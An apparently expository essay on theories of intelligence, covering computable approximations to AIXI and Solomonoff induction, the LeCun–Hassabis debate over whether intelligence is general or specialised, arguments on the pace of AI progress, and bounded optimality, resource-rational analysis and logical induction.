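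Kim and Lee compared a computable version of AIQI with MC-AIXI-CTW on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid. They used context tree weighting in both agents and ran each test eight times. AIQI did better on all three problems for the same amount of computing time. It decides much faster because it runs no simulations. MC-AIXI-CTW can play optimally, but it needs orders of magnitude more computation. The three problems are very small, so we can't tell much from them about whether the advantage would last on a problem like Pac-Man.

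### Training a network on random programs

Amortised prediction does not use the mathematical shortcut that makes context trees fast. Researchers train a neural network in advance on a great many sequences, until its output approximates the weighted average over hypotheses in one pass, instead of calculating that average for each new sequence.

The example with three hypotheses shows why training can produce Bayesian predictions. Suppose a network is trained on 112 sequences in the proportions of the original weights, so 64 come from "all zeros", 32 from the fair coin and 16 from the alternating rule. Nobody tells the network which source produced which sequence. About 18 of the sequences begin with 0101: 16 from the alternating rule and 2 from the coin. The next bit is 0 in about 17 of those 18. A network that has learned this frequency will give 0 a probability of 17/18, the same probability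 that Bayes' rule gave, but the network doesn't have to compare any hypotheses to get it.

Log loss is a measure of prediction error that is also the length of a compressed file. A network's average log loss on the training sequences equals the unavoidable loss due to randomness plus a term that measures how far the network's probabilities are from the Bayesian average. That term is never negative and is zero only when the two agree. Training a network to reduce its log loss therefore pushes it towards the Bayesian predictor for whatever mixture of sources produced the data.

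In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) chose a mixture of training data that leads towards Solomonoff induction. They ran randomly generated programs on a universal machine and trained networks, including transformers (the kind of network behind current language models), to predict the output. Random programs define the universal prior, so their outputs are samples from it. In practice, the researchers had to limit the programs' length and running time, but they plan to relax those limits as networks and training sets grow. They conclude that this data is valuable for training and that networks can learn universal prediction strategies from it.

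Sampling avoids running every program, but it rarely draws any particular long one. A given 40-bit program will turn up about once in a trillion samples, and a given 100-bit program practically never. A network can do well on sequences from longer programs only if what it has learned from short ones carries over, which no theorem guarantees.

### From random programs to internet text

Genewein and colleagues combine these two lines of work into an argument about current AI. Large language models begin with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict an enormous collection of text by reducing its log loss. If the network is large enough and the text varied enough, pretraining can be seen as a resource-bounded approximation of universal compression, and the approximation improves with scale. The results on Self-AIXI and AIQI suggest that a good enough predictor could also do most of the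 planning. The AIXI approach would then add explicit search and decision-making, somewhat as current systems do when they use extra computation on a hard question before answering it.

On this basis, Genewein and colleagues think there may be no fundamental theoretical obstacle to improving current methods a great deal, but they call the argument "neither complete nor conclusive". It assumes that the networks can represent good enough predictors and that training can find them. How closely current systems match the planning half of the recipe is an open question, and the models still have clear weaknesses in learning continually, handling very long inputs and planning reliably. Genewein and colleagues also grant that the theory was not the main driver of modern AI, so it did not predict the success of language models.

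The argument also needs an assumption about the training data. Training on log loss leads to the Bayesian predictor for the mixture of sources that produced the data. When the data comes from random programs, that mixture approximates the universal prior. With internet text, the mixture reflects what people have chosen to write about, which gives a great deal of weight to cookery and very little to most short programs. A perfect predictor of text would be extraordinarily capable, but it would be perfect for that mixture. Calling it nearly universal assumes that human writing covers a wide enough range of patterns. That may be true, but it does not follow from Solomonoff's theorem.

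### Which guarantees survive approximation

The strictest view is that no computable approximation can have any of the optimality properties of Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg concluded this in 2018, according to *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026). It agrees with the earlier proof that for every computable predictor, there is a computable sequence on which it does no better than guessing.

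In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) study a less demanding case, in which a network's total log loss, averaged over the training mixture, is only slightly worse than the ideal predictor's. They ask how well such a network predicts in one particular environment. They used AI tools to develop and draft the proofs, which they say they checked and revised.

Let η be the extra loss in bits and w the environment's weight in the training mixture. For sequences of bits, and with squared errors measured as before, their result puts the network's total error at no more than about

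0.55 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w)

The first term is similar to Solomonoff's own limit and grows slowly as the environment becomes rarer. The second comes from the approximation and grows in inverse proportion to w. With an extra loss of only 0.001 bits, the limit for an environment with a weight of 2^(−10) is about 6, which is hardly worse than the ideal. For a weight of 2^(−30), the ideal predictor's total error is at most about 10, but the limit for the network is about 590,000.

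Li and Teng prove that this guarantee cannot be improved by more than a constant factor. For example, a predictor could be ideal except after one opening that has a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring. After that opening, it gives 0 and 1 a 50 per cent chance each for the next million bits. This flaw adds at most 0.001 bits to its average loss, which is too little to notice. But in an environment that always starts with that opening, the predictor is useless for the next million bits. The proof shows that such predictors exist but doesn't show that training tends to produce them.

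However, the guarantee can't apply to a real program on endless sequences. Under it, a predictor with a finite extra loss relative to true Solomonoff induction has a finite total error in every computable environment. Every computable predictor has an infinite total error in at least one such environment, so its extra loss must be infinite. For real networks, the result is meaningful only for sequences up to some fixed length. Li and Teng leave open how well predictors trained on sequences of one length will do on longer ones.

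Average performance suffers much less. If the test environments occur as often as they did in training, the extra squared error is smaller than η, however rare some of the environments are. A model can therefore have excellent average scores and still fail badly on an unusual task. Li and Teng suggest that this helps explain why language models do well on benchmarks but poorly in rare situations. Separate evidence is needed to show whether those failures come from imperfect approximation or from something else in the networks.

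The choice of universal machine also matters more for an approximate predictor than for an exact one. If two machines' program lengths differ by up to 20 bits, replacing one machine's prior with the other's raises the error limit of exact Solomonoff induction only by an amount proportional to 20. For an approximate predictor, Li and Teng's bound multiplies η by 4^20, or about a trillion, so a loss that was negligible under one machine might be enormous under the other. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* proposes to learn which universal prior to use by placing a prior over the choices, but this method is as incomputable as Solomonoff induction itself.

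Li and Teng recommend changing the training data. If designers reserve 1 per cent of it for an important family of tasks, the average extra error on that family depends on the 1 per cent rather than on how rare the tasks were originally. With an extra loss of 0.001 bits, the limit is about 7, up to a constant factor. Mixing random-program data with real data can provide similar protection, as can replaying old data while training a model on something new. All of this works with a single general learning method, as Sutton would want. But someone still has to decide which tasks are important enough to get a share of the data, because the learning method doesn't determine this.

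## The view that intelligence is many specialised methods

Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), thinks AIXI shows that the hard part of intelligence is coping with limited time and memory. With unlimited computation, a perfect agent is easy to write down. Tomasik quotes him in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* as saying that without the need for efficiency, "AI and AGI are trivial problems".

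In chess, for example, the program for perfect play is short but would take far too long to run. Almost everything else in a real chess engine is there for that reason.

"Trivial" is probably too strong, since somebody still had to state the problem the perfect agent solves, which was Hutter's reason for proposing AIXI. The argument also shows only that a real mind needs shortcuts, not that it needs many different ones. The shortcut for averaging over context trees, for instance, works on any sequence of bits. People who think intelligence is a collection of specialised methods need further reasons to believe that one or a few good shortcuts would not be enough.

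### Minsky's society of simple agents

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave the best-known statement of this view in his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*. He wrote that the power of intelligence comes from "our vast diversity, not from any single, perfect principle".

Minsky described the mind as a large collection of "agents", each too simple to count as intelligent. One of his examples is a child building a tower of blocks. An agent called Builder switches on three others: one to choose a place for the tower, one to add blocks and one to decide when to stop. Adding a block takes further agents that find a block, pick it up and put it on top. None of the agents understands towers, and Builder only switches the others on in the right order.

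On this account, a large part of growing up is learning to manage skills one already has. Young children often say that there is more water after someone pours it from a wide glass into a tall, thin one. Minsky suggested that a child has one agent that judges by height and another that judges by width, and that at first the child relies on height. An older child sees the glasses no better, but has a manager that ignores both agents when they disagree and lets a third judge by whether anyone added or removed water.

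Minsky supported these ideas with plausible sketches, not with experiments or proofs. The sketches show how unintelligent parts could add up to an intelligent whole, but they don't rule out a simpler explanation. Late in life he also called Solomonoff's theory of prediction the most important discovery since Gödel's, and urged people to spend their lives working on practical approximations to it. That is compatible with his book if the approximations turn out to be varied, but he evidently saw some use in a single ideal.

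### What a blank mind could not learn

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two of the founders of evolutionary psychology, argued in the early 1990s that a mind with no built-in content could not have survived.

One argument for this view is that there is no general signal of success to learn from. Evolution favours whatever leaves more copies of an animal's genes in later generations, but animals can't observe that in time to change their behaviour. The signals they can observe differ from one problem to another. A sweet taste, for example, helps them choose food but not a mate.

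They also argued that some useful rules are impossible to learn in one lifetime. The biologist William Hamilton showed in 1964 that natural selection favours helping a relative if the benefit to the relative, multiplied by the degree of relatedness, exceeds the cost to the helper. Relatedness is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins, so help that costs one unit must bring a sibling more than two units, or a cousin more than eight. An animal could not discover these numbers by trial and error, because their effects appear only in the make-up of later generations.

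Their remaining argument is that there are too many possible courses of action to search them all. A creature that chooses among 100 actions each minute has 10^120 possible sequences of actions in an hour, about as many as Shannon's estimate for the variations in a game of chess. Without some way to narrow the choice, it would starve long before it found a good sequence.

The arguments from signals and from unlearnable rules show that something must be built in, but it could be goals instead of methods. AIXI also needs a built-in goal, since its formula takes the reward as given. An animal born with hunger, pain, a liking for sweetness and an attachment to those it grew up with could pass all these signals to a single general learner. The signals would guide the learner as lamps guide someone trying to find the right setting for 100 switches. The argument from numbers rules out trying every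 possibility, but context tree weighting shows that a general method doesn't have to do that. A mind evidently has to start with a good deal of content, but that content could be in a hundred separate mechanisms or in one learner's goals and starting assumptions.

### LeCun and Hassabis on whether people are general

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argued in a Paris talk that AGI is a misnomer because human intelligence is "quite specialized". Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes part of the talk.

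In December 2025 he went further on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck*. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and that people only have the illusion of being general. For example, he said people are terrible at chess compared with machines because they don't have enough memory to explore the tree of possible moves. He added that computers could do calculus decades ago, but robots still can't do what any cat can.

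Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he called brains "extremely general", because in theory a system with their architecture could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described both brains and today's large AI models as approximate Turing machines. He acknowledged that Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, may not play perfectly, given his finite memory and the limited time for each move. Hassabis was more impressed that people had invented chess at all, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

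Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and Shwartz-Ziv published a longer answer in 2026. A central point in their case is that every real brain and computer has finite memory and time. They say that Carlsen "is not objectively good at chess" but good by human standards, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*. In their view, evolution specialised people for certain tasks, and people feel general only because they can't perceive their blind spots. Even under idealised conditions, they write, the brain covers only "an infinitesimal fraction" of possible problems.

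LeCun has used the optic nerve to show how small a fraction of all possible tasks a brain can perform. The nerve from one eye has about a million fibres. If each fibre is either on or off, a visual task such as "is there a cat?" assigns a yes or a no to every possible pattern of fibres. Two fibres have 4 patterns, which allows 16 tasks, and three fibres have 8 patterns, which allows 256. A million fibres allow 2^(2^1,000,000) tasks. A brain that stored 10^16 bits, a generous estimate, could be in at most 2^(10^16) states, so it could perform practically none of these tasks.

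The calculation is correct, but it also applies to every computer that anyone could build. Almost all of the missing tasks are lists of answers with no pattern, which no learner could work out from examples, not even AIXI. To show that people are specialised in a sense that matters, LeCun needs tasks with patterns that people would miss.

Yann LeCun has suggested a thought experiment in which a surgeon shuffles the fibres of a newborn's optic nerve into a fixed random order. The signal would contain the same information, but LeCun is confident that the child would never learn to see nearly as well, because the visual cortex relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the picture. Describing the shuffle takes about 18.5 million bits, roughly the content of 19 million-bit pictures. The shuffle would therefore add at most about 18.5 million bits to Solomonoff induction's total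 prediction loss, however long the viewing lasted. Nobody has done the experiment on a child, but if LeCun is right, the brain falls much further short of Solomonoff induction on shuffled pictures than on ordinary ones.

Hassabis's theoretical claim also needs a qualification. People are universal in the sense that a person with enough paper and patience can carry out any program. But no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern, so if brains are computable, they can't either, however much time, memory and data they have.

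### One system for proteins and laundry

Goldfeder and his co-authors also argue that finite resources favour specialists. Their main example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which made dramatic progress because its training and architecture were chosen for that one task. They doubt that a system that had to both predict protein shapes and fold laundry could match a specialist at either task, unless it developed separate specialised parts.

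One reason is negative transfer, in which training on one task makes a model worse at another. Suppose a model has a single adjustable number, and the best value is 2 for one task and 8 for the other. Training to minimise the total squared error on both tasks would set the number to 5, which is off by 3 for each. Giving each task its own number would remove the conflict, but the model would then contain two specialists.

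Sharing can also help when there are only a few noisy examples of each task. If the best values for two tasks are 5.0 and 5.2, a model trained on all the examples may do better at both tasks than two models each trained on half. AlphaFold 3, published in 2024, handles DNA, RNA and small drug-like molecules as well as proteins, and its developers reported that it was more accurate than many tools designed for just one of those kinds of problem. This suggests that the best specialist may cover a wider field than its designers first supposed, although all of these problems involve molecules, so the result is no evidence that practice with laundry would help.

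Goldfeder and his co-authors accept Sutton's bitter lesson, although it seems to count against specialisation. They distinguish knowing about a subject from specialising in it. They expect engineers to need less knowledge of proteins to build a system that predicts how proteins fold as computing power grows, but they think the system will still benefit from concentrating its training on proteins. AlphaFold 3 is consistent with the first expectation, because it dropped some of the rules about protein geometry that were built into its predecessor.

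This makes the two positions compatible, because Sutton's lesson is about what designers should write into a program, not which tasks it should practise. But it means giving up an older version of the specialised view, in which experts must work out each method by hand. The same general learning procedure could produce all the specialists that Goldfeder and his co-authors have in mind.

### Where the two sides disagree

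Much of the disagreement between LeCun and Hassabis is about the word "general". LeCun objects to using it for human-level ability because people are bad at so many things. Hassabis uses it for a wide range of abilities and reserves "universal" for unlimited ones. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, an article on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, presents an argument for Hassabis's usage, which is that humans are "paradigm examples of general intelligence" and people can recognise clear examples without knowing exactly where the boundary lies. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, denies that general intelligence is a unified capacity. It predicts that AI systems will combine superhuman ability in some areas with surprising failures in others, so there would be no single answer to how general a system is.

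In place of AGI, Goldfeder and his co-authors propose the goal of Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, meaning a system that can learn to beat people at anything important that people do and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it picks up new skills. The two sides are close here too, because many people who talk about AGI would be delighted with such a system, and it would need a very capable general learner.

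Hassabis and LeCun also seemed to hold similar views of the systems of the time. Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos in January, both said separately that current language models were not a path to human-level intelligence. By May their emphases differed. The Decoder reported that Hassabis thought AGI was possible within five years, while LeCun said that current AI was not intelligent.

Hassabis and LeCun do disagree about some facts, including how much a general ability to learn explains what people have achieved outside the tasks their ancestors faced. Hassabis's examples of science and aircraft are strong evidence that such an ability exists, though generations of accumulated culture contributed to both. LeCun's example of chess shows that the ability is inefficient at some tasks, which Hassabis doesn't deny.

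Another question is whether predicting text one piece at a time can ever produce reliable long-range reasoning. LeCun and his co-authors argue that errors grow exponentially with the length of the output. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, the chance of no errors is about 37 per cent after 100 steps and below 1 per cent after 500. This assumes that the errors are independent and that the system never notices and corrects one. A system that checks its work can do much better, so the argument's strength depends on how well a system can find its own mistakes.

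### Sending each problem to the right method

Specialised methods are of little use unless each problem reaches the method that can solve it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought this was a serious difficulty for Cosmides and Tooby. He believed that perception and language work through specialised modules, but in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000) he argued that the whole mind could not work this way.

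If the mind has a module for catching people who take a benefit without giving what they owe in return, something must first recognise that a situation is an exchange. If that recogniser examines situations of every kind, then at least one part of the mind is less specialised than the module. If it examines only some kinds, something else must select what reaches it, and the same problem applies to that selector.

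One answer is that no part of the mind needs to do the routing. The anthropologist Clark Barrett compared modules to enzymes, which float among thousands of kinds of molecule and react only with those that fit. Every module could have access to the same pool of information and respond only to what matches its own template. Minsky's agents compete in a similar way. If the agents that build towers and the agents that knock them down stay deadlocked for too long, their shared manager for playing with blocks loses influence and the child goes to eat.

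Another answer, used by engineers, is to let the system learn the routing. In a mixture-of-experts network, a small router scores many sub-networks for each piece of text and sends the piece to the one or few with the highest scores. Training adjusts the router and the sub-networks together, so nobody has to specify which sub-network handles what. Goldfeder and his co-authors cite this design as evidence that apparently general models do best by specialising internally. But the router takes in every piece of text, so Fodor could still say that it is more general than the sub-networks.

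This concession is limited, because Fodor's regress can stop at a fairly simple device. A post office sorting machine, for example, accepts every letter but reads only the postcode, so it does a specialised job without needing another machine to sort its input.

The harder part of his objection is that situations don't come labelled with the method they need. An invitation to dinner could be a kindness, a trade or a bribe, and telling which might depend on a contract the host hopes to win next month. Almost any fact could turn out to be relevant, and a router that responds to simple cues would miss most of them. Tomasik, who is sympathetic to the specialised view, also thinks the hard part of building AGI is joining narrow abilities into an agent that can tell which of them to use. If he is right, a large share of intelligence may lie in choosing between methods, and calling the mind a collection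 of methods doesn't explain how it chooses.

### What this would mean for the pace of progress

The number of separate methods in intelligence might affect how suddenly AI could improve. The economist Robin Hanson, who worked as an AI researcher for nine years, says he never saw one overall design do hugely better than other reasonable ones, and that getting many details right mattered more. He argues that to learn much better than its rivals, a project would have to improve at "hundreds of specific kinds of learning", which is very difficult for a small team. Tomasik agrees and concludes that a single insight is unlikely to produce an enormous leap and that progress will probably be gradual.

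Suppose a system's overall ability is the average of 200 equally important skills. An insight that makes it ten times better at one of them raises the average by only 4.5 per cent. If the skills depend on one another, the effect can be smaller still, because the weakest skill limits the others. But an insight into learning that improved every skill by 50 per cent would raise the average by 50 per cent.

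Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who long debated the question with Hanson, thinks insights of that kind do occur. His example is a DeepMind program that learned to play dozens of Atari video games from the screen pixels, without being changed for each game. He makes a similar point about AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which used few of the refinements that other Go programs had accumulated.

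Tomasik grants that a general tool can sometimes make many specialised ones obsolete, but he doubts that such cases prove much. Few people had tried hard to write programs for most Atari games. The 2015 version of DeepMind's Atari player was below human level at Ms. Pac-Man, and in 2017 researchers at Microsoft beat that game with a system designed for it alone. DeepMind's player also scored nothing at Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, until researchers added a bonus for exploring. Go's rules are so simple that a program can manage without outside help, which is unlikely to be true of most real-world problems.

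Later systems have strengthened Yudkowsky's case. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari set, including Montezuma's Revenge, though it combined several years of separate improvements. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, used one learning algorithm for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and overtook a leading chess engine after about four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. It trained a separate network for each game, so the general algorithm still produced specialised players. Language models have since learned a far wider range of skills from a single training procedure. Hanson's experience of AI research ended about twenty years before he wrote, when neural networks were small and most AI programs relied on knowledge that people had entered by hand.

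The inference therefore holds only if each of the hundreds of specialised methods in a capable mind takes its own time and effort to acquire, and no improvement in learning can speed up many of them together. Tomasik gives one reason to expect this, that human abilities depend on a culture that built up slowly by trial and error. But people have written down much of what they learned, so a system that learns from text can acquire it without repeating the trial and error. It would still have to wait for skills that nobody has recorded, or that depend on slow experiments, such as testing a new drug.

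Sudden change could also come without any new insight. Tomasik thinks the speed of digital minds and the ease of copying them are perhaps the best arguments for a rapid transition. A machine that worked 10,000 times as fast as an engineer could do the work of about 10,000 engineers, assuming the work could be scaled up in that way. This would be true whether the machine relied on one general method or on hundreds of specialised ones.

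## The view that intelligence is the best use of limited computation

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, objected in the 1950s to economic models in which people always make the best choice, because real people and firms have limited time and ability to think. He proposed studying bounded rationality, meaning sensible choice within those limits, and asked what a system would look like if "effectiveness in computation is one of the most important weapons of survival".

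His best-known answer was satisficing, or taking the first option that is good enough. Someone who wants to win at least $5 might look through a list of seven gambles, find that the second always pays between $5.50 and $9.75, and take it without reading the other five. Satisficing describes much of human behaviour, but it doesn't settle how high to set the target or whether another procedure would do better.

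In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good proposed maximising expected reward minus a penalty for deliberation. A chess player would then examine whichever lines of play led to the best move in the time allowed. But working out which lines to examine is also hard and uses up some of that time. Optimising that calculation would take a further calculation, and so on.

### Choosing a program instead of an action

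Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), avoided this regress by asking for the best program instead of the best action or the best deliberation. Let M be a machine, and let V(l, M, E) be the value of what happens when M runs program l in environment E. If the designer gives each environment a probability p(E), the bounded-optimal program is

l* = argmax(l) Σ p(E) V(l, M, E), over all programs l that M can run

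The environment keeps changing while the program runs, so time spent computing, or deciding what to compute, lowers V if it makes the program act too late.

A tournament chess program that searched every line to the end would choose perfect moves, but it would run out of time and lose. Russell and Subramanian call a pattern of behaviour feasible only if some program on the machine produces each action when it is needed. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs. At least one of them must have the best expected results against a given group of grandmasters, although nobody knows which.

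The formula resembles Legg and Hutter's score for universal intelligence, which AIXI maximises, but nearly every term is different.

| | AIXI | Bounded optimality |
|---|---|---|
| What the theory selects | The best action in each cycle | One program, in advance |
| Candidates | Every possible policy | Programs that machine M can run |
| Environments | All computable ones | A class that the designer specifies |
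| Weights | 2^(−K(μ)) | Probabilities p(E) for that class |
| Time to think | The environment waits | The environment carries on |
| Existence | No computer can run it | Some program always qualifies |

If a designer weights all computable environments as AIXI does, the bounded-optimal program is the one that comes closest to AIXI's reward among those the machine can run. AIXItl doesn't meet this standard, because it is compared with programs that run for t steps but takes about 2^l times as long itself.

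Most designers would choose a much narrower class of environments, and the best program might then be very specialised. A thermostat's program could be the best one its chip can run for keeping a room at 20 degrees. Bounded optimality therefore measures how well a program uses its machine for a given job, not how intelligent the program is. Russell and Subramanian propose it as a basis for AI mainly for complex environments and reasonably powerful machines.

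Limits on computation can also change which behaviour is rational. In a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds, players with unlimited computation always defect in equilibrium. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman showing that players with limited memory can mostly cooperate in equilibrium. In the simplest case, a player can't count the rounds and so can't plan to defect in the last one.

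### Mail sorting with an unknown deadline

Russell and Subramanian found bounded-optimal programs for a very simple machine, which runs a fixed sequence of decision methods. When time runs out, it acts on the answer from the best method that has finished. Their example is a mail sorter that reads handwritten postcodes and must deal with each letter before the next arrives.

Suppose a mail sorter can read postcodes with a quick method, which takes 1 second and is right 40 per cent of the time, or a slow one, which takes 6 seconds and is right 90 per cent of the time. If the next letter always arrives after 8 seconds, the sorter should use only the slow method. If the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds, either method alone sorts 36 per cent of letters correctly. Running the quick method and then the slow one raises this to 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9, or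 51 per cent, because the sorter has only the quick answer 60 per cent of the time and both answers 30 per cent of the time.

In a simulation, Russell and Subramanian chose sequences from 40 neural networks with different running times, assuming that slower networks were more accurate. At six letters a minute, the rate at which the sorter achieved most, the best sequence did about 7 per cent better than the best single network on the same hardware. In a separate test, the advantage of using a sequence grew as letters arrived less regularly.

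The best program here is a small collection of methods, from crude to careful. Its advantage comes from having an answer ready at any time. This gives some support to the view that intelligence consists of many methods, but these methods all do the same job.

### Optimal on a faster machine

The strict definition is hard to work with because a small change in a small machine's speed or memory could change which program is best. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a weaker property, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program has this property if, for some fixed number k, running it on a machine k times as fast gives results at least as good as any program achieves on the original machine. The comparison uses the worst case among environments of equal complexity and has to hold only for environments that are complex enough.

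This allowance lets designers build one program for many kinds of deadline. Suppose they know the best program for each deadline of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on. The combined program runs these in order. If the deadline turns out to be 5 seconds, the 8-second program is at least as good as anything designed for 5. Running all the programs up to that one takes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds, or 3.75 seconds on a machine four times as fast. The same argument works for any deadline, so a fourfold increase in speed makes up for not knowing the deadline in advance.

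However, the definition sets no upper limit on k. Russell and Subramanian say they would be satisfied with a program of this kind unless k were enormous. Levin search has a similar guarantee with a factor of 2^L, where L is the length of the best program in bits, so the guarantee is useless if that program is 100 bits long.

### What a computation is worth

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply bounded optimality to people. They start with a problem people need to solve, then list the available mental operations and how much time and effort each takes. They derive the procedure whose expected benefit most exceeds the time and effort it requires, compare it with what people do, and revise their assumptions if the two differ.

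The same subtraction gives the value of a single computation, which is the expected improvement in the decision minus the value of the resources used. Suppose someone can take a safe option worth 5 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or 10. Without further thought, they should take the risky option, which is worth 6 on average. If thinking would reveal its true worth, they could take it when it is worth 10 and the safe option otherwise, for an average of 7.5. The thinking is worthwhile if the resources it uses are worth less than 1.5. If the risky option were worth either 6 or 10, they would choose it either way, so the thinking would be wasted.

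AIXI makes a similar calculation when it decides whether to explore, but it counts only information from the environment and ignores the computation its own thinking uses. When that computation is limited, even choosing the first step can be hard, because two facts may settle a decision together even though neither helps alone. Lieder and Griffiths describe a model that avoids this problem by considering only the immediate benefit of each step. It predicted people's imperfect searches for information better than a model that assumed perfect choice.

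Other studies measured how well people balance good decisions against time spent. In one set of planning tasks, people achieved about 86 per cent of the best possible balance, although their individual steps matched the optimal strategy only about 55 per cent of the time. In simple judgments about moving dots, people gather more evidence than would maximise their reward per second.

The method can also predict behaviour that nobody had described before. In one experiment, people chose between bets whose payoffs were hidden until they clicked on them. A computer program searched for the best strategy when stakes were low and one outcome was much more likely than the rest. The strategy it found was to check only the payoffs for the most likely outcome and stop at the first that was high enough. This combines satisficing with take-the-best, the heuristic of deciding by the most important consideration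 alone. A follow-up experiment confirmed that people use this strategy in the situations where it is optimal.

This approach also suggests a partial answer to Fodor's worry that almost any fact could be relevant to a decision. Lieder and Griffiths cite an analysis in which Thomas Icard and Noah Goodman found that it is often best to ignore all but the one to three most relevant variables. But a mind still needs a way to find those few variables without much computation.

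### Deciding on a single sample

Vul, Goodman and colleagues asked in *One and Done* (2014) how much thought a decision deserves if people think by imagining possible outcomes. Suppose a driver must choose between a bridge and a tunnel and, given everything the driver knows, there is a 70 per cent chance that the bridge is faster. An ideal reasoner would always take the bridge and be right 70 per cent of the time.

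A more limited driver can't calculate that figure, but can imagine one possible state of the traffic at a time. Each imagined case is a random sample from the driver's beliefs, so it favours the bridge with probability 0.7. A driver who follows one sample is right 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Following the majority of three samples raises this only to about 61 per cent.

Now suppose the driver faces many such choices, each taking 10 units of time to carry out, and each sample takes 1 unit.

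| Samples per decision | Accuracy | Time per decision | Correct decisions per 1,000 units of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 58% | 11 | 52.7 |
| 3 | 61% | 13 | 47.2 |
| 5 | 63% | 15 | 42.3 |

When time counts, taking one sample is the optimal method because it gives the most correct decisions, although each decision is much less reliable than the ideal reasoner's. An exact calculation with 70 per cent accuracy would do better only if it took less than about 3.3 units of time.

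The result depends on the payoffs. If a wrong choice loses as much as a right one gains, five samples are best in this example. Vul and colleagues averaged over all degrees of confidence and found that one sample was still best with these payoffs, as long as acting took less than about ten times as long as sampling. More efficient rules for deciding when to stop sampling also used few samples.

Some evidence suggests that people do something like this. In an experiment on sorting objects into two categories, the proportion of people who chose each category matched the ideal Bayesian prediction almost perfectly, but the answers of more than 100 individual participants looked as if each person had adopted one or a few possible rules. Similarly, when people guessed how long a cake would stay in the oven, the spread of their guesses matched the spread of real baking times. Lieder and Griffiths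 add that people choose the more likely option more consistently when more money is at stake, as the theory predicts if they take more samples.

These findings are compatible with people reasoning crudely as individuals but ideally as a group. They don't show how anyone obtains a sample. Vul and colleagues assume that people can draw samples from the correct Bayesian beliefs, and their conclusion holds only if drawing them takes little computation.

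### Beliefs about unfinished calculations

Standard probability theory doesn't account for uncertainty that more thinking could remove. Suppose someone wonders whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If it is, this is a mathematical truth, so it follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability require a reasoner to be at least as confident of a statement as of anything that implies it. An ideal Bayesian would therefore have to be as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2, without doing any calculation.

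*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a standard for reasoners who haven't had time to work everything out. It treats a reasoner's beliefs as market prices. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 30 cents means 30 per cent confidence. A slow theorem-proving program keeps publishing new proofs as trading goes on. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trading strategy that risks a limited amount can make unlimited profits from the reasoner's prices.

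For example, suppose the market always charged 30 cents for a share in "the nth digit of π is a 7". A trader could sell one share for each digit and pay out a dollar on about a tenth of them, for an average profit of 20 cents a share. The profits would grow without limit, so a logical inductor's prices can't stay at 30 cents. If no quick method can predict the later digits, the prices approach 10 cents.

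Some statements can't be proved or refuted, so bets on them would never settle. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that the theory deals with this by considering every assignment of true and false that basic logic still allows. Unprovable statements can then have prices above zero, and the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one.

Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets the standard and prove that it learns many patterns long before it could verify them. For instance, if a program only ever produces outputs in a certain range, the algorithm comes to expect this without running the program every time. Given unlimited time, its beliefs do better than Solomonoff's M, in the sense of dominance. This doesn't contradict the proof that no program can compute M or match its guarantee, because the beliefs the algorithm approaches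 are uncomputable, even though its beliefs on any given day can be computed.

The algorithm is still impractical. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that it uses its resources inefficiently, and their guarantees either hold only in the limit or have poor bounds on how long they take to become useful. The algorithm also doesn't select which questions to work on. The standard limits the computing time of the traders who might exploit the reasoner, but it doesn't penalise the reasoner for its own computing. It is therefore a theory of belief under limited computation that doesn't yet cover how to allocate that computation.

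### Who finds the best program

Bounded optimality guarantees that a best program exists, but finding it may be harder than the original problem. The number of programs that fit in 8 megabytes has about 20 million digits, so nobody could test them all. Russell and Subramanian report that even for the simple mail-sorting machine, choosing the best sequence can take exponentially many steps if the algorithm can only look up the deadline probabilities one at a time. They expect strict bounded optimality to be difficult to achieve for more complex agents.

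This problem is less damaging than in AIXItl, which has to run its enormous list of programs again for every decision. A designer can search for a program once and then use it a billion times. Lieder and Griffiths similarly argue that people don't need to work out the best heuristic for every decision, because evolution, childhood development and learning have already done much of the searching.

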